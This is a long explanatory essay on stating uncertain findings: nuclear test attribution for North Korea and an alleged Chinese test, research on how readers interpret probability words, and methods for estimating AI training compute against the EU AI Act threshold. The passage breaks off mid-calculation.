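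On the day of the January 2016 test, the White House spokesman said the initial analysis was "not consistent with North Korean claims of a successful hydrogen bomb test". By 29 January, The Washington Times had relayed a CNN report that American intelligence thought North Korea might have tried to test parts of a hydrogen bomb and partly failed. Analysts had looked again at the seismic data and concluded that the explosion was more than twice as deep as they first believed, which was consistent with preparations for a larger bomb. The spokesman's statement remained accurate after this revision because it included the word "successful", but anyone who had shortened it to "not a hydrogen bomb" would have had to retract that.

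In September 2017 North Korea claimed "perfect success" in testing a hydrogen bomb for a long-range missile. Four days later, an American official told reporters that nothing so far was inconsistent with the claim, but that the government didn't have a conclusive view. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, ran a headline that the claim "appears true" and reported that Washington had "tentatively concluded" that the device was a hydrogen bomb. The official had said something much weaker, that the evidence hadn't ruled out a hydrogen bomb. At that stage it may not have ruled out a large fission bomb either.

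Officials also mentioned the hydrogen design as if it were established. Two days after the test, a news item from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) said that there was no official measurement yet of "the force of the hydrogen weapon", which expressed uncertainty only about the yield.

General John Hyten, who commanded America's nuclear forces, was more careful. On 15 September he said, "I as a military officer assume that it's a hydrogen bomb", and gave the size of the explosion as his reason. This was a sensible assumption for someone planning a defence, and it didn't commit him to claiming that anyone had shown the device was a hydrogen bomb. *2017 North Korean nuclear test*, the article that quotes him, also cites a commentator who drew the opposite conclusion from much the same size, putting the yield at 160 kilotons and considering this far too small for a hydrogen bomb.

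Radioactive debris might have resolved the question, but the CTBTO found none in 2017. It had detected radioactive xenon after the 2013 test, but AFP's *First radioactive traces from N. Korea nuke test* (2013) reported that the xenon couldn't show whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium.

### The event in China on 22 June 2020

North Korea's announcement made attribution much easier, because analysts then knew where to look and a nuclear explosion became the obvious explanation for an ambiguous signal. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test, but China denied it.

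On 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that his government "is aware that China has conducted nuclear explosive tests". In posts reproduced in TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*, he said that China "conducted one such yield-producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and had used *decoupling* to hide its activities. Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves.

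DiNanno's wording contained no hedge. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the State Department was more cautious in 2019, when it said China had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018 but did not allege a violation of the test-ban treaty.

The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, responded in a statement the same day (CTBTO, 2026). He said that the monitoring system had detected nothing at that time "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test, and that later analysis hadn't changed this finding. He also said that the system can detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

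Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said in an interview that this reply "fully demonstrates" that the American accusation is groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He clearly read too much into the reply, because the accusation was about a muffled explosion and the CTBTO had just stated the size below which its system might miss one. If the system would probably have found nothing whether or not China had carried out a small hidden test, finding nothing is weak evidence either way.

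On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, cited as evidence a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion" and calling it "quite consistent with what you would expect from a nuclear explosive test". His language was much stronger about the event being an explosion than about it being nuclear, since "quite consistent" would also describe a chemical explosion of the same size.

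The CTBTO then reported "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" in a second statement, and said it couldn't assess their cause with confidence from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026). If the staff couldn't tell what caused the events, they had no good grounds for suggesting in the first statement that nothing consistent with a nuclear test had occurred. On 6 February, the CTBTO could accurately have said, "We recorded two events that were too small for us to identify", and the Chinese ambassador could have made less use of that statement.

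The second statement doesn't fit Yeaw's account well either. He described a single explosion, but the CTBTO gave two locations about 60 kilometres apart. The positions are probably rough for such weak signals, so the discrepancy doesn't show that he was wrong, but it does need an explanation.

Independent seismologists took a middle position. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion. But it said on 19 February that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when the data come from one station, and that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR that the signal was weak and that a natural event was still possible. The same comparison of waves had clearly separated North Korea's tests from their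 aftershocks, but the data for this event were much poorer.

American officials never gave a yield for the alleged test, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The simple equation gives about 28 tons of TNT for a magnitude of 2.75, although it may not hold for such a small event in different rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the National Academies that expected decoupling in rock to reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If the event was a decoupled nuclear explosion, its true yield would then have been between about 560 and 1,100 tons, not far from the "hundreds of tons" that DiNanno mentioned for tests China was preparing. Because the calculation assumes a decoupled nuclear explosion, it can't be evidence that one took place.

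Further work on the seismic record may help. In *cross-correlation*, seismologists search new recordings for stretches that closely match a known event, so they can find signals too weak for routine processing. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, applied the method to that day's data and argues that it can now recover events that the CTBTO's data centre didn't report at the time. Another report that Liang cites suggests that old recordings from a known test site might allow seismologists to detect explosions of only a few tons. However, the argument in February was mostly about how to explain the event, which is harder than detecting it.

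The two sides could agree about the seismic evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose that 90% of small explosions and 10% of small earthquakes would produce this pattern of waves at a single station, a likelihood ratio of 9. A seismologist who assumes that only one in a hundred small tremors near the site is an explosion would end up with odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. An official who had secret reports of test preparations might start at even odds and end up at 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show how much could depend on information that the United States hasn't published. If Yeaw's confidence came partly from such reports, he should have said so, even without describing them. Instead, he presented his conclusion as though the seismic signal alone supported it.

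Outsiders have found little other evidence. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) noted on 17 February that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation. An analysis of satellite images, described in IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast*, was inconclusive. Inspectors could look for radioactive gas at the site, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, which requires nine more ratifications, including by China and the United States.

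The United States has meanwhile been collecting better reference data. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing China is accused of. The data may help seismologists recognize a muffled explosion and estimate its size, but not determine whether it was nuclear.

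## How readers interpret graded statements

After North Korea's second test, readers had to guess what American officials meant by "probably". Psychologists have studied such guesses by showing people sentences from official reports and asking what probability the authors had in mind.

### The numbers readers attach to words

Much of this research uses reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In the panel's 2007 report, "very likely" meant a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" meant one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 13 sentences based on that report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. The volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the IPCC authors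 intended, and the lowest and highest values they thought possible. Some saw only the words, some could open the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a range of percentages beside each term.

A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Among those who saw no percentages in the text, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, more than three times the panel's upper limit. Readers generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they thought it was less sure than it was. The same thing happened in a later survey with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 responses (Budescu 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Printing the range beside the word brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning and made them more alike across languages, which matters for any report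 that several governments will read in translation.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with the American intelligence scale from Directive 203. The researchers recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and gave them eight sentences from real intelligence reports. One group saw only words such as "likely". A second also had a link to the official table, a third could see the official range by moving the mouse over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets. The ranges readers gave overlapped with the official ones by an average of 32% for words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse and 66% with the brackets.

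The link had so little effect partly because fewer than half the people who had it clicked on it. Those who did looked at the table for about two of the eight sentences. A key at the back of a report therefore can't replace a number in the sentence.

The overlap scores understate how well readers did, though. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 60–70% is within the official band of 55–80%, but scores only 10/25, or 40%, because their range is narrower. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, use a measure without this penalty. They report that it raised the scores in the earlier experiment but didn't change the advantage of printing the numbers.

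Their own experiment also tested numbers without words. They gave 1,202 people in the United States and Canada a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants had seen the scale moments earlier, although some saw a version without percentages. Among those who received only the word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were still nearly identical, at about 50%.

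Many of these people had answered 50%. About 37% of the word-only group gave that answer, compared with 9% of those who saw both word and range and 6% of those who saw only the range. The forecast said that "half" the civilians would survive or die, which may have prompted some readers to answer 50%, but it can't explain the difference between the groups because they all read the same word.

People also often say "fifty-fifty" to mean "I don't know". Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60% and other analysts put it at 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation" because they "could not say definitively that bin Laden was there". It's hard to tell whether his number described the balance of the evidence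 or just the lack of proof.

The table shows how often readers' best estimates fell inside the official band in the three experiments.

| Experiment | Scale | Word alone | Word and range | Range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues | climate panel | 47% | 59% | not tested |
| Wintle and colleagues | US intelligence | 59% | 82% | not tested |
| Mandel and Irwin | NATO | 40% | 69% | 69% |

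The rows aren't directly comparable because the bands differ. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 86% is right on the American scale but wrong on the climate panel's. Budescu therefore proposes setting the bands to match how people already use the words, which raised agreement from 26% to about 40% in his reanalysis. That would help with the middle of the scale, but people tend to read even strong words as fairly moderate, so a scale based on ordinary usage might have no word for a probability of 99%.

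Not everyone at the climate panel saw a need for change. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote one of its authors, N. H. Ravindranath, as saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and none had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because a policymaker who thinks "very likely" means 65% doesn't know he has misread it and so has no reason to object.

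### Effects on decisions

A misread probability matters most if it changes what officials do. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 national security officials taking advanced military courses, most of them American officers at about the rank of colonel. The officials read invented proposals, such as a hostage rescue, with probabilities given either in words or as percentages. They rated their support for acting and for waiting to learn more, each on a scale from 1 to 7.

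The main group of 208 officials judged three proposals, each in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version. Percentages lowered their support by an average of only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. The exception was the neutral hostage rescue, where support fell by 0.92 points. One such result among nine combinations would be weak evidence, but the other 199 officials, who read only that version, reacted similarly. With percentages, their support for acting fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

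Friedman and colleagues interpret this as greater caution, but the officials may instead have taken the word to mean a higher probability than the number. In the neutral version, the hostages were either "likely" to be at the suspected location or had a 65% chance of being there. Readers in the Directive 203 experiment took "likely" to mean 73% on average, so the word may have made the mission look better than the analysts intended, and the number may simply have corrected that impression.

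Confidence also seems to affect decisions when analysts explain what they mean by it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, divide it into three parts:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how much the judgment depends on facts about this case and how much on prior belief.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how far apart sensible analysts' estimates could be.
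- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much further study might change the estimate.

These three can vary independently. An analyst with poor evidence might expect a decisive laboratory result tomorrow, which is a good reason to wait, or might expect no further evidence. In an experiment with national security officials, each of the three separately affected how the officials judged a decision. This suggests that officials can use such distinctions when someone spells them out, but it doesn't show that they can infer them from the words "low confidence" alone.

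Friedman and Zeckhauser also cite a real example, the Syrian reactor, from the memoir of Michael Hayden. Hayden, then director of the CIA, had no doubt that the building was part of a weapons programme but told President Bush that he could say so only with low confidence. By Hayden's account, Bush replied that his policy required an imminent threat and decided not to bomb the building. Bush decided that the claim was too poorly supported to justify an attack, not that it was false, and confidence levels are supposed to inform this kind of decision.

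### Ways to overread or dismiss a finding

Readers can misread a report by attaching the wrong number to a probability word. In the nuclear cases, readers and officials also made several other mistakes, and the remedies differ.

The simplest way to distort a graded statement is to drop the hedge, as when a headline about the 2009 test changed "strong reason to believe" to "no doubt". People might be less likely to drop a percentage than an adverb because the percentage is part of the claim, but these experiments didn't test what happens when one person repeats a finding to another.

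People can also keep the hedge but broaden the claim. In the Libyan case, they treated evidence about ore and a container as evidence that North Korea had supplied the uranium. This can happen with numbers too. *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (National Research Council, 2013) describes a score for how readily a nuclear material could be used in a weapon. The score was useful because officials could discuss it without revealing secrets, but people repeated it without mentioning the processing the material would need first.

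Readers can more easily interpret a graded statement differently when it describes an event vaguely. If a report says that a "large" change is unlikely, two readers can agree on the probability but disagree about what counts as large.

A third mistake is to confuse confidence with probability. Directive 203's rule against stating both in the same sentence is meant to prevent this. Suppose a report gives even odds that the material came from plant A and states high confidence in that estimate. An official who remembers only "high confidence" and "plant A" will believe that the laboratory has found the source.

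Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take low confidence in a claim to mean that the claim is false. Some listeners probably did this when they heard that American intelligence had "low confidence" in its judgment about the purpose of the Syrian site.

Readers may also take "not excluded" to mean "no evidence", and sometimes they are right. Suppose a test never excludes a pellet that plant A made, but excludes 95% of pellets made elsewhere. A pellet that passes has a likelihood ratio of

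1 / 0.05 = 20

in favour of plant A, which is moderate support on the European forensic scale. If the test excludes only 10% of pellets made elsewhere, the ratio is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence at all. A laboratory could write "we cannot exclude plant A" in both cases. Readers need to know how many wrong sources the test would have ruled out. Without that, they can also overread the phrase, as Yonhap did in 2017 when it turned "nothing inconsistent" with a hydrogen bomb into a tentative conclusion that it was one.

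Two phrases can express the same probability and still lead readers to different decisions. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it was described as having "some possibility" of working as when its success was described as "quite uncertain", although other people had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. "Some possibility" directs attention to reasons the treatment might work, and "quite uncertain" to reasons it might not.

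Finally, some readers want to dismiss the finding. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the climate panel use its uncertainty as an excuse to reject its conclusions altogether. No wording will persuade such readers, but stating exactly what is uncertain makes it harder for them to misrepresent the report to others.

### The case against numbers

Many intelligence professionals would rather not use numbers to express probability. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which tried percentages in 1976, told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone" using them this way. The usual objection is false precision, because an analyst who writes "70%" seems to have calculated a figure that may be a considered guess. The National Research Council likewise found policymakers wary of numerical answers to complex problems, because they feared that a result that only looked quantitative would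 determine policy.

Part of this objection concerns whether the extra precision means anything. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Rounding the forecasts to categories as coarse as the usual words made them less accurate, which suggests that the difference between 65% and 75%, both of which might be called "likely", can carry information. These forecasters had practised and received scores, however, and an analyst who has never checked a forecast against the outcome may lose less by rounding.

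The rest of the objection is that readers might trust a number too much, anchor on it and stop looking for more information. In the experiments with officials, however, those who saw percentages were no keener to act and, in the second group, were more willing to wait. Wintle and colleagues also describe a Canadian intelligence unit where analysts wrote phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)" during an eight-year trial. The analysts resisted at first, partly because the figures might look scientific, but got used to them. This account comes from the manager who promoted the numbers, so it is only modest evidence.

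Ranges can mislead readers in a different way. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, but a reader could reasonably think that the analysts had considered this case and couldn't narrow it further. Mandel and Irwin would drop the words so that a range can express the analysts' own uncertainty. Budescu would keep the words for readers who prefer them and let authors narrow the range when they can, for example to "likely (65–75%)". Readers understood words and numbers together as well as numbers alone, so comprehension gives little reason to prefer either proposal. It matters more that the range describes the analysts' uncertainty about the specific finding instead of the standard definition of a word.

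Analysts may also fear that using numbers exposes them to blame. If an event they called "unlikely" happens, they can argue about what the word meant, but "20%" leaves less room for argument. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that when a low-probability forecast turned out to be wrong, forecasters kept more credibility if they had used a number. Words did better when such a forecast turned out to be right, and the format made no difference for high probabilities. So the fear seems misplaced in the case that probably worries analysts most, when a threat they played down materializes.

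The strongest evidence against numbers comes from their effect on the people who write the estimates. Friedman and colleagues asked officials and members of the public 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy grew in 2014. People who answered in percentages were more overconfident than people who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was largest among the weakest performers. They may have started from certainty and come down only to 90% or 95%, whereas "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80%. Using numbers can therefore make an analyst's view clearer to readers but the analyst's judgment somewhat worse.

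Training may fix some of this. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their estimates. *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (The Japan Times, 2025) reports that the study collected more than 60,000 assessments from officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners, who tended to be overconfident. Military colleges have since built the training into their core courses, according to Olson (2025) in *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials*. The study tested the estimates officials made themselves, so it provides little evidence about how they read other people's.

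### Wording supported by the evidence

The best-supported practice is to print the probability in the sentence itself, as a percentage or a range. A word such as "likely" can accompany the number, but defining the word elsewhere in the report is not enough. Reports should also define the event precisely and make the range as narrow as the evidence allows, because readers in the Illinois experiment gave narrower answers when they saw narrower ranges. Positive wording is probably safer than negative wording, because readers of the intelligence sentences disagreed more about "unlikely" than about "likely".

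The evidence for explaining confidence is thinner, but it favours giving the reason and saying what could change the estimate. A laboratory might write:

"There is a 65–75% chance that plant A pressed this pellet. Our confidence is low because we have only six pellets from the plant for comparison. We expect twenty more next month, and they could change this estimate substantially."

An official who reads this can see how likely the claim is, what it covers and whether waiting a month would be worthwhile. The analyst who chose 65–75% still needs some training and a record of past estimates. Without them, the number may be wrong even though it is clear.

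The case for putting numbers in the text is strong for general readers, because researchers have found the same benefit with different scales, countries and languages. It is weaker for policymakers, because the three main experiments on what the words mean tested a university community, volunteers from the public and an online panel, not officials. More numerate readers followed the official scales somewhat better, so a well-trained official might need the numbers less.

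The experiments on decisions included officials, and Friedman and colleagues found that they generally reacted to numbers the same way as the online sample. This gives some reason to think that the other results also hold for officials. But the officials tested were mid-career officers judging invented missions, with no advisers to consult and nothing at stake. A minister usually hears a finding from an aide who has already shortened it, whereas the experiments tested only people who read the original sentence.

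## Stating how much compute a model was trained with

Analysts can rarely estimate training compute precisely, yet a developer's legal duties may depend on whether that compute exceeds a fixed threshold. For an open-weight model, the main uncertainties are how much text the developer used and which stages of the work to count.

### The formula

The standard estimate for a language model is

C = 6ND,

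where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A token is a word or a piece of one.

The 6 comes from counting operations. When a model processes a token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, so this *forward pass* takes about 2N operations. In training, the computer then works back through the network to calculate how each weight should change. This *backward pass* takes about twice as many operations, because at every layer the computer has to calculate how the error depends on both the layer's weights and its inputs. The two passes together take about 6N operations per token.

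If a developer trains on the same text twice, D includes it twice. The formula leaves out the arithmetic of comparing each token with earlier ones, which can matter when the training texts are very long.

Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which means that only some of their sub-networks process any given token. N is then the number of active parameters, not the total. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) gives figures for one such model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and a training text of 17 trillion tokens. The estimate is

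6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

An analyst who mistakenly used all 400 billion parameters would get 4.1 × 10²⁵, about 31 times as much, and put the model well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

### What the released files show

An analyst can work out N from the weights and the accompanying description of the network, which includes how many experts process each token.

The files don't normally state the number of training steps, the chips the developer used, or D. Only some developers publish these figures. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models but has given no figure for the later Qwen3.8, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Analysts often fill such a gap with an older number. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen3's 36 trillion for the Qwen3.5 models in a chart of mathematical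 ability against compute, and says so. This is a reasonable guess, but a reader who saw only the chart might think Alibaba had disclosed it.

Analysts can at least check a developer's figures against each other. Prignano and colleagues report that they trained their model, Limite, for about 449,000 steps of 524,000 tokens each. Multiplying these gives 235 billion tokens, close to the 237 billion they state. This check would catch an accidental error, but not a developer who misreported all the figures consistently.

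### Methods for inferring the missing quantities

The most direct way to look for traces of training text in the weights is to examine the *embeddings*. A model has a row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and training on a token changes its row. Zhang and colleagues measured the length (*norm*) of these rows in four open-weight models, using unused vocabulary entries to see what an untrained row looks like. They then counted how often ordinary tokens occur in 540 megabytes of public text to work out how row length corresponds to frequency.

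They tested this on tokens that stand for single bytes, the units in which computers store text. Thirteen byte values never occur in validly encoded text, and in all four models the rows for exactly those thirteen looked untrained. The estimates of how often tokens occurred were less reliable. For the byte tokens that models use to spell out unusual characters, the typical estimate was within about 12% of the figure from public text in one model and within a factor of 4 in another. In the other two it was too low by a factor of 50 to 60, because the rows of very common tokens get shorter again above a certain frequency. The figures from public text are also uncertain, since nobody outside the companies knows what mixture of text the models were trained on.

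Even a perfect version of this method would reveal only a token's share of the training text. A particular byte could make up one in 50,000 tokens whether the run had 5 trillion tokens or 25 trillion. Zhang and colleagues had to assume a total of 36 trillion tokens to turn shares into counts. The method can therefore support a firm conclusion that a model never trained on certain tokens, but it can't estimate D.

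For closed models, which customers can use but not download, even the number of parameters is usually secret. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, infers a model's minimum size from how well it has memorized famous texts, since larger models usually memorize more. Nikolić gave models fragments of 37 works, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. To test the method on 19 open models that don't use a mixture of experts, Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18. Every prediction was within a factor of two of the actual size.

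For mixtures of experts, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on the total number of parameters. The bound was correct for all 16 models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Nikolić argues that such a model can't remember more than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. But the method's central estimate for WizardLM-2 was 302 billion parameters, and the true figure was 176 billion. The bound held for that model only because Nikolić halves the central estimate as a precaution. Sixteen models is also a small sample, because a method that failed one time in six would still pass every test about one time in twenty.

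For closed models, the method gives results such as "Claude Opus 4.6 has at least 433 billion parameters". This is useful, but it doesn't give even a lower bound on training compute, which depends on the active parameters and on D. A developer could also make a model look smaller by training it to forget popular books.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what data a developer had used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They compared the weights before and after fine-tuning, then searched public text for examples that would push the weights in the same direction. In a test on sorting news stories into categories, a model trained on the examples they found reached 80% accuracy, against 66% with randomly chosen examples and 88% with the real data. This can show an analyst what kind of data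 would have produced a similar model, but not how much data the developer used. The method also assumes the analyst already knows the number of training steps, which is close to what someone estimating compute wants to find out.

Researchers can also infer a model's training compute from its capability. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models, describes how Epoch's researchers do this when a developer discloses very little. They fit a curve of test scores against compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that matches the new model's score. They combine many tests and try to compare models of similar efficiency.

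But a high score is weak evidence that a developer crossed a compute threshold, because training efficiency varies a great deal. DatologyAI trained a model with 1.8 × 10²² FLOP that outperformed another company's model trained with 1.9 × 10²³, so an analyst who inferred compute from the scores would wrongly conclude that DatologyAI used more. In a more extreme case, Limite scored 94% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, after an estimated 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Prignano and colleagues put that at one to three orders of magnitude less compute than the models that match it. The developers reported both results themselves. Limite also does poorly outside mathematics, so a broad set of tests would distinguish it from models trained with more compute.

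Finally, analysts can work from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed the developer achieved. Epoch AI uses the example of OpenAI's ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second. If the developer achieved 30% of the peak, the estimate is

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

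At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Utilization in large runs is typically between 30% and 50%. Because of this uncertainty, Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

A developer's hardware can also rule out some amounts of compute. A developer that had only 1,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, could not have used more than about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the chips always ran at full speed. This holds only if the developer had no other chips, which can't be determined from the model's files.

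None of these methods recovers total training compute from the weights alone. An estimate for an open-weight model combines a measured N with a disclosed or guessed D, so the report should give the source of D.

### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI gives each record in its database one of three confidence labels. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI redefined the labels as 90% intervals in June 2024, and none of the later changes listed there affects the definition. The table applies each label to an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column, which is not from Epoch AI, assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it.

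| Label | Error factor | 90% interval | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 85% |
| Likely | 10 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ to 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 69% |
| Speculative | 31 | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 63% |

The word "Likely" could easily mislead someone used to intelligence reports. In Directive 203 it means a probability of 55–80%. In Epoch AI's database all three labels stand for a probability of 90% and differ only in the width of the interval. "Likely: 2 × 10²⁵" therefore means that the true value could well be a fifth of that or five times as much, not that the figure is probably right.

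Epoch AI assigns the labels based on which details are missing. If the developer reported everything except how efficiently it used its chips, the record is still Confident. MedBERT's developers reported training for one week on one chip but didn't say which number format they used. The format could change the estimate by a factor of 4, so the record is Likely. GPT-4 is Speculative because the estimate relies on secondhand reports about its training. In a January 2025 copy of the database page, Epoch AI also marked Speculative models with a question mark on its graph so that readers wouldn't treat those estimates as precise.

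Each record has only one label, which describes the least certain of three values: compute, parameters (N) and amount of training data (D). An open-weight model may therefore be labelled Speculative because nobody knows D, even though anyone can count its parameters. It is better for a report on a single model to give the uncertainty in N and D separately, because an official who knows that D is the uncertain value will know to ask the developer for it.

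### The EU threshold and its counting rules

A developer whose model crosses the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has two weeks to notify the European Commission, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The law firm Freshfields adds that this duty can begin before training ends if the developer can foresee crossing the threshold, and that the developer may contest the model's classification as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. A finding that a model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP therefore doesn't establish that it is dangerous, and the developer may still have duties if the model stayed below the threshold.

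In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says the total should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some important exceptions.

| Compute spent on | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that isn't public, including samples the developer discarded | yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | yes |
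| Generating synthetic data that is public | no |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) | no |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments whose results the developer discarded | no |
| Training a teacher model used in distillation | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | no |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | no |

The last exception matters to analysts who estimate compute from hardware. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them later. If a developer recalculates all of them, each token takes about 8N operations instead of 6N. An analyst who counted every operation the chips performed would overstate the legally relevant total by a third.

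The Commission lets developers choose their own method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith might therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. The 30% margin is meant for developers, who have their own training records. Outside analysts will seldom be that accurate, and even Epoch AI's highest confidence label allows for a factor of 3.

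Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also takes on a provider's duties, but generally only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original model poses systemic risk and the company can't be expected to know or estimate its compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. An analyst therefore has to know whether a model started from existing weights before choosing a calculation.

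### A model close to the threshold

Suppose that analysts examine a new open-weight model with 60 billion active parameters. The developer hasn't said how much text it used, but its earlier models suggest about 25 trillion tokens. The formula gives

C = 6 × (60 × 10⁹) × (25 × 10¹²) = 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just under the threshold.

The analysts are 90% sure that their figure for D is right to within a factor of 2, so the 90% interval for C runs from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is

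σ = ln 2 / 1.645 ≈ 0.42,

because 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. The threshold is ln(10/9) ≈ 0.105 above the estimate, which is a quarter of a standard deviation. About 40% of the curve lies beyond that point, so there is about a 40% chance that the model exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP.

This calculation covers only the main training run. If later training added 20% more compute, the estimate rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵ and the chance of exceeding the threshold rises to about 57%. In Directive 203's terms, this changes the verdict from "unlikely" to "likely", although the analysts have learned nothing new about how much text the developer used. The Commission counts later training, so 57% is the better answer to the legal question.

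Synthetic data can have the same effect in a less obvious way. Suppose there was no later training, but the developer had a model with 60 billion active parameters write 15 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth for the training text. Writing takes only forward passes, so this used

2 × (60 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

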